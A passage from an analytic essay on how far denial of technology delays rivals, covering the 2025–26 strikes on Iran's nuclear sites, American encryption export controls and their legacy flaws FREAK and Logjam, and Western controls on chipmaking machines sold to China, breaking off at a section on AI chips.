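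Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Jones calculated in 2011 that, to produce enough material for a bomb, Natanz would take 49 days to go from 3.5% to 19.7% and only 12 more to reach 90%. Uranium already at 60% needs even less work, so a small hidden plant might be enough to enrich it to 90%. Iran would still have to turn the material into metal and build a weapon, which could add months or more.

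None of these estimates strictly measures a delay, because none gives the date when Iran would otherwise have had a bomb. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building one. If they were right, the strikes reduced a capability that Iran was holding in reserve, and it isn't clear that they delayed a bomb.

The IAEA can no longer establish how much uranium is in Iran's stockpile or where it is. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports that the agency's estimate of 440.9 kg dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. According to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026), experts think Iran may still have enough for up to ten bombs if it is processed further.

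Iran may also have a fourth enrichment plant. It declared one at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since the strikes. It cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). In the quarter before the IAEA's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr. At the meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's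 security concern has some basis, because inspectors' reports about a site could help an attacker find it again, but refusing access also leaves Iran free to move the uranium unobserved.

By then a second war, which broke out on 28 February 2026, had brought new strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). In August, Ben Ari's *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (2026) found that the war was draining American military stocks and political support. Iran was disrupting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, and the future of its nuclear programme was still unresolved.

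Iran has not tested a bomb in the year and a half since June 2025, but this doesn't prove right those who predicted a setback of years. The attackers struck again after eight months, so nobody can tell how far Iran would have got if they had left it alone, and Iran may not have tried to build a bomb. Outsiders can be confident only that Iran has lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium, and that they know much less about what remains than they did before the first strike.

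### Does an attack strengthen the will to build?

Critics' main fear is that such strikes persuade the target it needs a bomb. There is little statistical evidence on this, partly because there are so few cases. Researchers could compare only 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks appear to have delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime raids were less effective, because they often failed or the attackers didn't know where the important sites were. The most successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, which is also when the attacker has the weakest case under international law.

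These findings are about delay. The effect of an attack on a government's determination is harder to measure, because states tend to attack governments that already seem determined, and a target that continues its programme might have done so anyway. Iraq is more informative than most cases because former insiders have described what Saddam decided before and after the strike, although they disagree.

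In her policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state at the start of its research may find the cost of beginning again too high and may struggle to find another supplier. This fits Syria, which shows no sign of having rebuilt the suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. An attack might either discourage or provoke a state halfway to mastering the technology. A state that can already produce bomb material will rebuild faster, and its officials and scientists have more invested in carrying on. Braut-Hegghammer likens this pattern to a bell curve, although the risk she describes keeps rising as the target becomes more advanced.

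In 2011 she placed Iran in the most advanced group. Its leaders did not seem to agree on building a bomb, and she warned that an attack could speed up its development. The evidence since June 2025 neither confirms nor refutes her warning. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran's Negotiating Position* (2026) reports that in July American analysts didn't expect the strikes to soften Iran's negotiating position. But a government can refuse to bargain without having decided to build a bomb, so this is better evidence of whether bombing makes Iran compliant than of whether it makes Iran want a weapon.

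Coercion has sometimes coincided with a change in policy, as in Libya, which may have wanted its programme mainly to bargain with. Pressure works better on a government that has an acceptable way out. Iraq had none after 1981, when Saddam told Jafar that he needed something to deter another Israeli attack.

### What an attack leaves behind

An air strike can destroy a centrifuge plant but not what the people who built it have learned, so some attackers have tried to kill those people too. Reiter mentions the murders of three engineers who worked for Iraq's programme before 1981, possibly by Israeli agents, and in June 2025 Israel killed more than ten Iranian nuclear scientists. Such killings could cripple a small team that depends on one or two experts, but Iran has worked on centrifuges since the 1980s and has had decades to train replacements.

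Knowing how to build centrifuges is less useful without the parts. Montgomery notes that sabotage and export controls together can hold back a centrifuge programme if the country has difficulty making the machines itself. This probably explains much of what Stuxnet achieved. Iran had a limited supply of replacements for the centrifuges that broke because it had trouble buying materials abroad. The same attack on a country that could make centrifuges freely would have delayed it by only a few months. Sabotage therefore becomes less effective as export controls weaken and the target learns to make its own parts.

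A strike on equipment delays the programme at most by the time it takes to rebuild, so an attacker that wants a longer delay has to find the new site and strike again. Inspectors regularly visited Iran's main enrichment plants and measured its uranium until the strikes of June 2025 ended those inspections. Iraq rebuilt in places that inspectors didn't visit. Each round of bombing tends to make the next one harder to plan, and an attacker may not know when another is needed.

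Braut-Hegghammer doubted in 2011 that repeated strikes could be a lasting solution. "Strikes can buy time," she wrote, "but to what end?" She pointed out that Iran, Iraq and Libya had all at some point offered to trade their nuclear capabilities for better relations with the United States. Only Libya's offer led to an agreement that removed its programme, and American experts could count what it handed over. In Iran, nobody outside the government knows how much uranium survived.

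## American export controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for about fifty years, then dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. Export bans and bombs can delay a centrifuge programme because it needs parts that have to be made and shipped, but anyone can send an encryption program abroad over a telephone line. That makes encryption the clearest case for the inevitability view.

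### Why encryption counted as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all the buyers of good encryption equipment were governments, so American officials listed it as a munition. It kept that classification after banks and companies began to want encryption too, and Diffie and Landau (2005) explain in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* why this mattered. Exporting a munition required an individual licence naming the final customer, and getting one could take months. The State Department could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy something similar elsewhere.

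The United States controlled exports of encryption to protect its ability to eavesdrop. *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a National Research Council report requested by Congress, states that the main official aim was to "delay the spread" of strong encryption and its use. Licence applications also let the government see how new products worked and try to influence them. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would intercept less in the long run whatever they did, so they expected the controls only to delay the spread.

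They had reason to worry about everyday use of encryption as well as its use by foreign armies. Diffie and Landau point out that an interception device has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. When few people encrypt, encryption marks a message as interesting. If millions of people encrypted their ordinary messages, even weakly, the eavesdroppers would run out of disk space.

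### What the rules allowed abroad

The strength of a well-designed cipher depends on the length of its key. A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1992 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits. The longer keys that the government freed in 1998 had 56 bits:

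2⁴⁰ ≈ 1.1 trillion keys

2⁵⁶ = 2¹⁶ × 2⁴⁰ ≈ 65,000 times as many

In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found a 40-bit key in eight days with one $83,000 graphics computer. The machine would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and, at the same speed, about 2,700 years to try every 56-bit key. The National Research Council's panel could find no technical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

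The rules let banks use encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American firms could usually get licences for their own foreign offices. But one multinational's customer-support office in China belonged to a Chinese company, so it did not clearly qualify for a licence. Encryption would have limited the damage when intruders broke into the office and apparently copied its papers and computer files.

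### How strong encryption got out

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography in "New Directions in Cryptography", as van Oorschot recounts in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*. The paper showed how two people who had never met could agree on a secret key even if others were tapping the line. An NSA employee unofficially warned a professional society that a talk on such work by Hellman and other Stanford researchers could break export law. The researchers gave the talk anyway after the university consulted its lawyers, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The NSA then hoped that an academic committee would recommend legal limits on research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send the agency their papers.

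In the early 1990s Philip Zimmermann, a programmer new to cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. A federal grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the version of a program that people can read, as a book in a typeface that scanners could easily convert back into a computer file. The government did not challenge the book. Its later rules exempted printed source code but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk, although officials reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan.

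Foreign companies were also selling encryption. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had identified 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. The National Research Council's panel read some of the foreign brochures and found serious mistakes. One product accepted single-character keys, and another came with advice to use one master key for a whole organisation. But the panel had no reason to think similar American products were better on average.

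American firms could legally help foreign suppliers. They could sell a program without encryption to a foreign company, which then added its own. RSA Data Security went further and announced a partnership with the Chinese government to fund work by Chinese scientists on new encryption software.

The controls also conflicted with the constitutional protection of free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials said he needed one for the program, a set of instructions in plain English and his academic paper, though they later exempted the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a district judge ruled that source code was speech. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld his victory by two votes to one. The majority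 held that the rules made people ask permission before publishing and gave officials "boundless discretion" to refuse.

The court withdrew that ruling in order to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before the rehearing took place, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein continued his suit and lost in 2003, because the judge found he no longer had grounds to sue. The courts therefore never finally struck down the controls, but Diffie and Landau write that the government had seen a real danger that the Supreme Court would do so.

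### The retreat of 1996–2000

The government tried for several years to trade longer keys for guaranteed access. In 1993 it proposed an 80-bit system called Clipper, with a trap door that let officials read messages, but few people wanted it. In 1996 it offered companies two years of fairly free exports of 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems from which the keys could be recovered. It dropped that condition in 1998 and relaxed the controls on 56-bit encryption generally. By then customers had decided they needed 128 bits, and they saw no reason to accept less because longer keys cost hardly any more to use.

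Foreign support weakened too. American diplomats persuaded the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to accept a common 64-bit threshold in 1998. But Europeans then learned of Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. European governments that had disagreed about encryption now agreed that they needed protection from American eavesdropping.

In 1999 a bill to free encryption exports passed five committees of the House of Representatives. In September the administration announced that it would change the rules itself, which let it avoid permanently losing its authority. From 14 January 2000 companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a single government review. Programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Officials kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over products that protected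 national communications networks, the main target of American interception. The European Union freed trade in encryption with its close partners that June, and the United States followed in July.

According to Diffie and Landau, another reason for the retreat came from inside the government. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but they had to keep paying for custom products as long as export rules discouraged companies from building in good security.

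### Did the controls delay everyday use?

Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, say flatly that the controls failed. That is right if the aim was to prevent encryption from spreading. Yet even Diffie and Landau, who criticized the policy, conclude that it "succeeded for forty" of its fifty years. This seems too generous. For much of that time hardly any civilians wanted encryption, so most of the delay in its spread would have occurred without the controls.

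The 1990s are a better test of the controls. The National Research Council's panel, which included many former officials, concluded that they had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of encryption worldwide. More than half of the world's information technology sales came from the United States, and few foreign firms offered ordinary software with encryption built in. Separate encryption programs could be downloaded, but they were less convenient and had little support, so large companies tended to avoid them.

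On the other hand, few Americans used encryption either, although they could legally buy any strength they liked. This suggests that many people abroad would also have ignored it if they had been free to buy it. But the comparison is imperfect, because the controls also weakened the products that Americans used. Netscape sold a boxed version of its browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States, but far more Americans used the free online version, which had to meet the export rules because foreigners could download it. The FBI told the panel that export controls "may well have slowed" the spread of encryption products in the United States. Diffie and Landau think the controls came to be used at least as much for this domestic effect as for their effect abroad.

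Netscape was selling the 128-bit version of its browser in the United States by February 1996, but export rules kept it from selling that version to most foreign customers until January 2000. The rules therefore delayed ordinary foreign users who wanted strong encryption in a familiar product by about four years. Many others would not have used it any sooner even without the rules.

The controls did not delay major powers, which made their own encryption, some of it practically unbreakable. The controls mainly delayed private citizens, small companies and poorer governments. American intelligence was surely interested in some of these, but what the agencies learned from the extra years of readable messages is secret, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the delay was.

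The cost in lost sales is nearly as uncertain. The panel heard estimates of the affected market that ranged from a few hundred million dollars a year to tens of billions, and it could not narrow the range. Vendors could count the contracts they had lost, but they didn't know how many customers had never asked them for a bid.

### The weak encryption that stayed behind

Some of the harm from the controls came 15 years after their repeal. When a browser connects to a secure website, it sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one. *A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) explains that TLS 1.0, a standard for such connections, included deliberately weakened methods to comply with the American rules. The next version of the standard dropped these "export-grade" methods, but software makers kept supporting them so that old programs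 could still connect.

According to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), experts had thought this was harmless because they believed that almost no servers still offered the weak methods, and that browsers and servers would choose strong ones in any case. Beurdouche and colleagues found a flaw, now called FREAK, that let an attacker between a browser and a server get around this choice. The attacker could ask the server for an export-grade key, and a bug made many browsers accept it. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) reported that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable.

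The key was 512 bits long, the export limit for public-key encryption, which needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers for the same strength. Few people could have broken such a key in the 1990s. By 2015, breaking one took hours and could cost as little as $100, according to Feisty Duck, a publisher of guides to internet security.

Researchers found a second flaw, Logjam, the same year. It affected the method of agreeing on a key that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. The server and the browser use the same large prime number p and a second number g. The server picks a secret number b and the browser a secret number a, and each sends the other a remainder after division by p:

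server sends gᵇ mod p

browser sends gᵃ mod p

shared secret = gᵃᵇ mod p

Each side can compute the shared secret from its own number and the remainder it received. An eavesdropper would have to work out a or b from the remainders, which is extremely hard if p is large enough. The export rules had limited p to 512 bits.

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, showed how an attacker could switch a connection to the weaker export-grade encryption without the browser noticing. Among the million most popular web domains, 8.4% of secure sites still allowed it, and 92% of those used one of two primes. Most of the work of breaking a connection depends only on the prime, so it can be reused against every site that shares that prime. After a week of computing for each prime, the researchers could break individual connections in about 70 seconds. Browser makers responded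 by rejecting short primes.

The researchers demonstrated these attacks but did not catch anyone using them, so the actual harm is unknown. The programmers who kept obsolete methods for 15 years also deserve some of the blame, but without the export rules they would have had nothing to keep. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016), a talk by one of the researchers, had the alternative title "Top 10 Ways Bill Clinton Broke TLS!" The weak methods meant for foreigners also left Americans exposed.

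### Why control failed

The National Research Council's panel thought governments could control encryption hardware about as well as other munitions. Software was harder to control. A disk holding an encryption program looks like any other disk, and one copy taken abroad can supply everyone who wants it, so a government would have to stop the first copy as well as most later ones.

People who copied a program also didn't need tacit knowledge, which Pakistan's engineers had lacked when they worked from stolen centrifuge drawings. Writing good encryption software also takes skill, as the mistakes in the foreign products show, but once one competent team has written a program, everyone else can run it without understanding how it works. PGP's users needed only an ordinary computer. Woodward and Rogoyski see the same problem in AI models that anyone can download.

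The nearest thing to a chokepoint was American firms' hold on the market for everyday software. Through it, the government could influence which encryption came already installed, but not which encryption people could get if they looked for it. That influence shrank as open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, became more popular, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it. By then, encryption was available from so many independent sources that silencing Zimmermann or Bernstein would have made little difference.

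The controls survived until companies began doing business over the internet, even though the mathematics had been public since the 1970s and people could already copy software. Free copying therefore doesn't explain the timing. Customers then wanted encryption in ordinary products, and American firms stood to lose them to foreign competitors. The software industry fought the controls for that reason, and the strong demand gave Congress a reason to listen.

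## Keeping chipmaking machines from China

Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, has ever built a commercial machine for printing the most advanced computer chips, whereas anyone with a telephone line could copy an encryption program. ASML charges about $250 million for each machine and has never sold one to a customer in China. Since 2019 the United States and its allies have tried to slow Chinese chipmaking by withholding these machines and, later, many older ones. If controlling a chokepoint can delay a large, rich and technically skilled rival, the delay should be visible here.

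### Why the machines are hard to replace

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to transfer a pattern from a mask onto the wafer, and other machines then etch material away or deposit more. Finer patterns let engineers fit more transistors on a chip and get more computing from the same electricity. The narrowest line a machine can print in one exposure is roughly

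line width = k · λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus. The factor k depends on the fab's methods and is about 0.3 in good production. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres (nm) and are called immersion machines because they hold a film of water over the wafer to raise the NA. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm:

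immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nm

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nm

Chipmakers name each generation of chips after a length, such as 7 nm, but the names no longer match any measurement on the chip. A lower number means a newer generation. DUV machines can make 7 nm chips if the fab splits a layer's pattern among several masks and exposes the wafer once for each, a technique called multipatterning. The extra exposures take time, and they spoil more chips because each has to line up with the others to within a few nanometres.

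EUV light is much harder to produce and focus. ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second and collect the light with mirrors that take months to make, according to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). ASML had a working prototype in 2001, but chipmakers didn't sell chips made with its EUV machines until 2019. Its Japanese competitors, Nikon and Canon, never produced a commercial EUV machine.

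*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) describes what a competitor would have to reproduce. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers. Some work only for ASML, including the partly ASML-owned subsidiary where the German optics company Zeiss makes its EUV parts. Much of the remaining knowledge is tacit. ASML's engineers spent years adjusting the machines inside the fabs of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a TSMC director described the two companies as "one team".

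Buyers of chipmaking machines also need the seller after the sale. A foreign mill owner in the 1840s might hire British workers to start up his machines, but ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff in their customers' fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think the machines would fail within a year without these staff. Unlike the customs officers in Rye, a government that controls servicing can therefore affect machines that a rival bought long ago.

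### From one blocked sale to a bill in Congress

The United States began pressing the Netherlands in 2018 to keep EUV machines from China, and the Dutch government blocked a sale in 2019. In October 2022 the Biden administration went much further, restricting exports of American equipment to Chinese fabs making advanced chips. For processors, that meant the 14 and 16 nm generations and anything newer. It also barred Americans from helping those fabs without a licence.

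American companies are strong in etching and deposition but don't make advanced lithography machines, so Washington needed its allies, as it had in CoCom. In 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment, and the Netherlands did the same for the more advanced immersion DUV machines.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described the approach as a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and normal trade in the rest. The aim was to keep the controls from steadily expanding, as the CoCom lists had.

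The controls have also widened. In 2019 the lithography controls covered a machine that no Chinese fab had. They now cover machines that Chinese fabs had been buying for years. Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* points out that immersion DUV machines make chips for phones and cars as well as weapons. Still, the list is far shorter than CoCom's was, and as of mid-2026 ASML could sell some Chinese fabs one of its older immersion models.

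The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in April 2026, would close that gap. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*, it would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China and name five Chinese chip companies as restricted by law. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' products, using its claim of authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The bill would also stop companies from servicing machines that the named firms already own. Its sponsors at first wanted to ban sales of a type of etching machine throughout China too, but a later amendment dropped this.

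The sponsors complain that the existing rules mostly restrict particular buyers, who can get around them. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, Senator Pete Ricketts said that Beijing does this through front companies, and that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign competitors. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", People's Daily Online reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). His government says it should decide for itself what Dutch companies may export. The Reagan administration had much the same quarrel with European governments over the gas pipeline.

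On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that a Democratic senator thought the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait. Late that day, negotiators released the text of the annual defence bill, which included the act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). By 9 December neither chamber had held its final vote, but Congress was expected to pass the new controls within days.

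### How Chinese fabs got their machines

Most of the leakage was legal, because the governments tightened the rules in stages, often after long public negotiations, and Chinese fabs used the time to stock up on machines. Low and colleagues report that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. In 2024 China accounted for 41% of ASML's system sales and spent a record $49.5 billion on chipmaking equipment of all kinds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes China's 7 nm chips to DUV machines bought from ASML before the restrictions took effect.

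China's EUV project relied on leaked knowledge and parts rather than whole machines. Reuters found that former ASML engineers, working under false names, built a prototype in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. China had begun recruiting chip experts abroad in 2019, with signing bonuses that started at about $420,000 to $700,000. The project bought second-hand parts from older ASML machines, sometimes through companies that hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film their desks, and they earn a bonus when they succeed. People familiar with the project said the machine would have been nearly impossible to build without the ASML veterans.

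### What China can make

China's most advanced processors come from SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, which makes them on ASML's DUV machines. SMIC uses its newest process, N+3, to make the Kirin 9030 processor for Huawei, the electronics company at the centre of China's chip effort. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of that chip, which found that SMIC is packing transistors more densely but is still in the 7 nm class and well behind foreign rivals in efficiency. SMIC's best process in 2026 is therefore in a class that TSMC reached in 2018, and TSMC now makes 2 nm chips.

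China also has trouble making enough advanced chips. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity is a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than Chinese chip design. SMIC doesn't publish its yield, the share of chips that work, but the additional exposures make a high yield harder to reach. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei nonetheless expects its next AI processor in early 2027, three quarters ahead of its original plan.

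AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The United States restricted exports of this memory to China in December 2024. Ma reports that CXMT, a leading Chinese memory maker, began mass-producing memory with a new generation of its technology in September 2026. But the two products it announced were low-power memory of the kind used in phones, which is easier to make than high-bandwidth memory.

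SMIC has remained profitable under the controls. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and its net profit more than doubled from a year earlier (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). Much of the growth came from power, memory and controller chips, which don't need the newest manufacturing process.

China has started making its own immersion DUV machines. Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had delivered its first five by the end of July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). Fabs are testing them rather than using them for volume production. Tom's Hardware reports that the company plans to make about 20 in 2027, while ASML delivers roughly 130 immersion machines in a typical year. An earlier Chinese design that SMIC has been testing resembles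 a model ASML introduced in 2008.

These machines are not fully Chinese either. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware blames late deliveries for limiting 2026 output to about five. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the flagship Chinese model uses Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML. Another weak point is photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that captures the pattern. Low and colleagues put Chinese producers' share below 1% even for the types used in DUV machines.

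The EUV prototype, finished in early 2025, fills nearly an entire factory floor and produces EUV light, but Reuters found that it had not made a working chip. Its builders struggled most to obtain optics as precise as those from Zeiss. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts with its EUV light source, compared with about 600 in ASML's production machines. In October 2026 a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt source with 90% domestic parts, which Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* describes as years from being usable.

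### How many years behind?

In 2024 ASML's chief executive put China 10 to 15 years behind. More recent estimates differ widely, partly because they refer to different events. The government aims to produce working chips on the EUV prototype by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. On a podcast, Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis made the forecast listed below. An estimate by the bank UBS appears in TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

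| Forecast | Immersion DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| People close to the project, December 2025 | no forecast | first working chips in 2030 |
| Dylan Patel, March 2026 | fully Chinese machines by 2030 | machines not yet ready for commercial use by 2030 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | large-scale 7 nm production in 2033–36 | large-scale production at 5 nm or below in 2037–39 |
| UBS, September 2026 | high-volume production in 2028–31 | unlikely before 2036 |

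A first working chip is a long way from a fab that makes money. ASML shipped its first EUV machines in 2006, 13 years before chipmakers used them commercially. Low and colleagues base their forecast on ASML's record. They add gaps of 12 and 14 years to the date of the Chinese prototype:

2025 + 12 = 2037

2025 + 14 = 2039

The estimate depends heavily on which ASML prototype the Shenzhen machine most resembles. If it is closer to the 2001 prototype, which preceded commercial chips by 18 years, the same method gives 2043.

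China also has advantages that ASML lacked. ASML tried xenon as its light source before settling on tin, and Chinese engineers can start with tin. They can recruit people who have already built the machine, and they have plenty of state money. They may also get useful help from AI, which Low and colleagues consider a large source of uncertainty. But Chinese suppliers and fabs have less experience than ASML's partners had. China's advantages still seem strong enough to make the early or mid-2030s more likely than 2039, though that is later than the government hopes.

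### Did the controls speed up China's own industry?

ASML says that a blockade would backfire by accelerating the progress of China's toolmakers, as 快科技 reported in *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company has an interest in saying so, since China provides about a fifth of its revenue. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), the bill puts up to $9 billion in sales at risk.

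But Chinese toolmakers are growing. Chinese fabs bought about 10% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2022 and 35% in 2025, above the government's target of 30%, according to industry association figures cited by Tom's Hardware. Naura, China's biggest toolmaker and now the fifth-largest in the world, had revenue of 6.05 billion yuan in 2020 and 27.14 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The memory maker YMTC used to get about half its equipment from American suppliers, but TrendForce reports that since the 2022 restrictions it has been moving towards fabs equipped mostly by Chinese firms.

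The controls probably helped Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers. The Shanghai company SMEE built a prototype of a 90 nm lithography machine in 2011 but has sold almost none, because fabs preferred ASML's better machines. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times in 2023 that no chipmaker had dared to switch on a domestic lithography machine. Without data from real production, a toolmaker can't find out what is wrong with its machines and improve them. Controls that cut fabs off from foreign suppliers give them a reason to put up with worse domestic machines while those machines improve, much as Napoleon's blockade gave French weavers a reason to buy French yarn.

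Some of the growth would have happened anyway. China founded SMEE in 2002 to build its own DUV machines, and began another national lithography programme in 2008. In 2014 it set up a state investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, and in 2015 its industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set greater self-sufficiency in chips as an official goal. All of this came before the Dutch blocked the EUV sale. Since the end of 2025 the government has also required fabs to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers, a rule it could have imposed without any American controls.

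Defenders of the controls conclude that denying China the machines changed the speed of its effort more than its aim. That seems right, but it doesn't fully answer ASML's complaint, which is about speed. China's many earlier programmes had produced little in lithography by 2019. The secret EUV project grew out of an initiative that began around then, and the recruitment drive started that same year. The timing suggests that the controls made China pursue its existing aim more urgently.

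Comparing kinds of equipment does not settle how much the controls contributed. Chinese suppliers have passed 40% of purchases in etching and deposition but reached only 18% in lithography, where they mostly sell machines for older chips and packaging. On the backfire view, lithography lags because fabs could still buy many DUV machines from ASML after American etching and deposition tools were cut off in 2022. But lithography is also much harder, and blocking EUV machines for seven years has not yet produced a Chinese replacement. Both explanations are probably partly true, so sales of Chinese DUV machines should rise if the MATCH Act passes, but more slowly than sales of Chinese etching tools did.

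The people Reuters interviewed about the EUV project said that export restrictions had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and had limited Huawei's output of advanced chips. They spoke anonymously, but they had no evident reason to make American policy look good. Their account makes sense because Chinese toolmakers rely on foreign lenses and other components, so controls on those parts slow them down too.

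China's state-run Global Times cites observers who say the country's move to domestic chips is irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules. If they are right, lifting the controls would not win back the lost customers. ASML's argument would also be weaker, because a country already doing all it can to replace foreign machines can't be provoked into doing much more.

### How long a delay?

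Export controls have probably delayed China's use of EUV for longer than they delayed the technology in any of the other cases. If SMIC had received an EUV machine in 2019, it might have needed until about 2025 to make chips with it commercially, because it had less experience than TSMC. If China reaches that point with its own machines in 2032, the controls will have delayed it by seven years, and if it takes until 2038, by 13. Even if the project's insiders are right about 2030 and commercial production follows at once, the delay will be five years. SMIC might have needed more than six years with the imported machine, in which case all of these delays would be shorter.

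The controls on DUV machines came later and leaked more, so they have mainly affected how many chips China can make. SMIC can make 7 nm chips, but its output depends on a stock of foreign machines that it can't easily enlarge. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that supports the MATCH Act, credits the tool controls with helping the US keep its lead in AI computing power, according to Manufacturing Dive.

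Export controls may delay China's ability to make its own chipmaking machines much less than they delay its production of advanced chips, and may even speed it up. With free trade, Chinese fabs would probably have kept buying from ASML, and China might not have had its own EUV machine until the 2040s. The controls could leave China with fewer advanced chips into the 2030s but bring forward the date when no foreign government can cut off its supply.

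The MATCH Act would strengthen both effects. Its ban on servicing would affect the ASML machines that make every advanced chip China now produces. Chinese fabs have already begun using outside engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running. If these repairs fail, SMIC will have to use whatever machines Aishengna can build.

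## Keeping AI chips from China

The controls on chipmaking machines limit how many advanced chips China can make, and a second set of American rules limits how many it can buy. These rules cover the processors used to train and run AI models. Nvidia designs most of them and TSMC makes them. Since 2022 Washington has tightened the rules, loosened them and tightened them again. Throughout that time, Chinese companies have obtained restricted chips by smuggling them in or renting them abroad.

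### Why chips can be controlled at all

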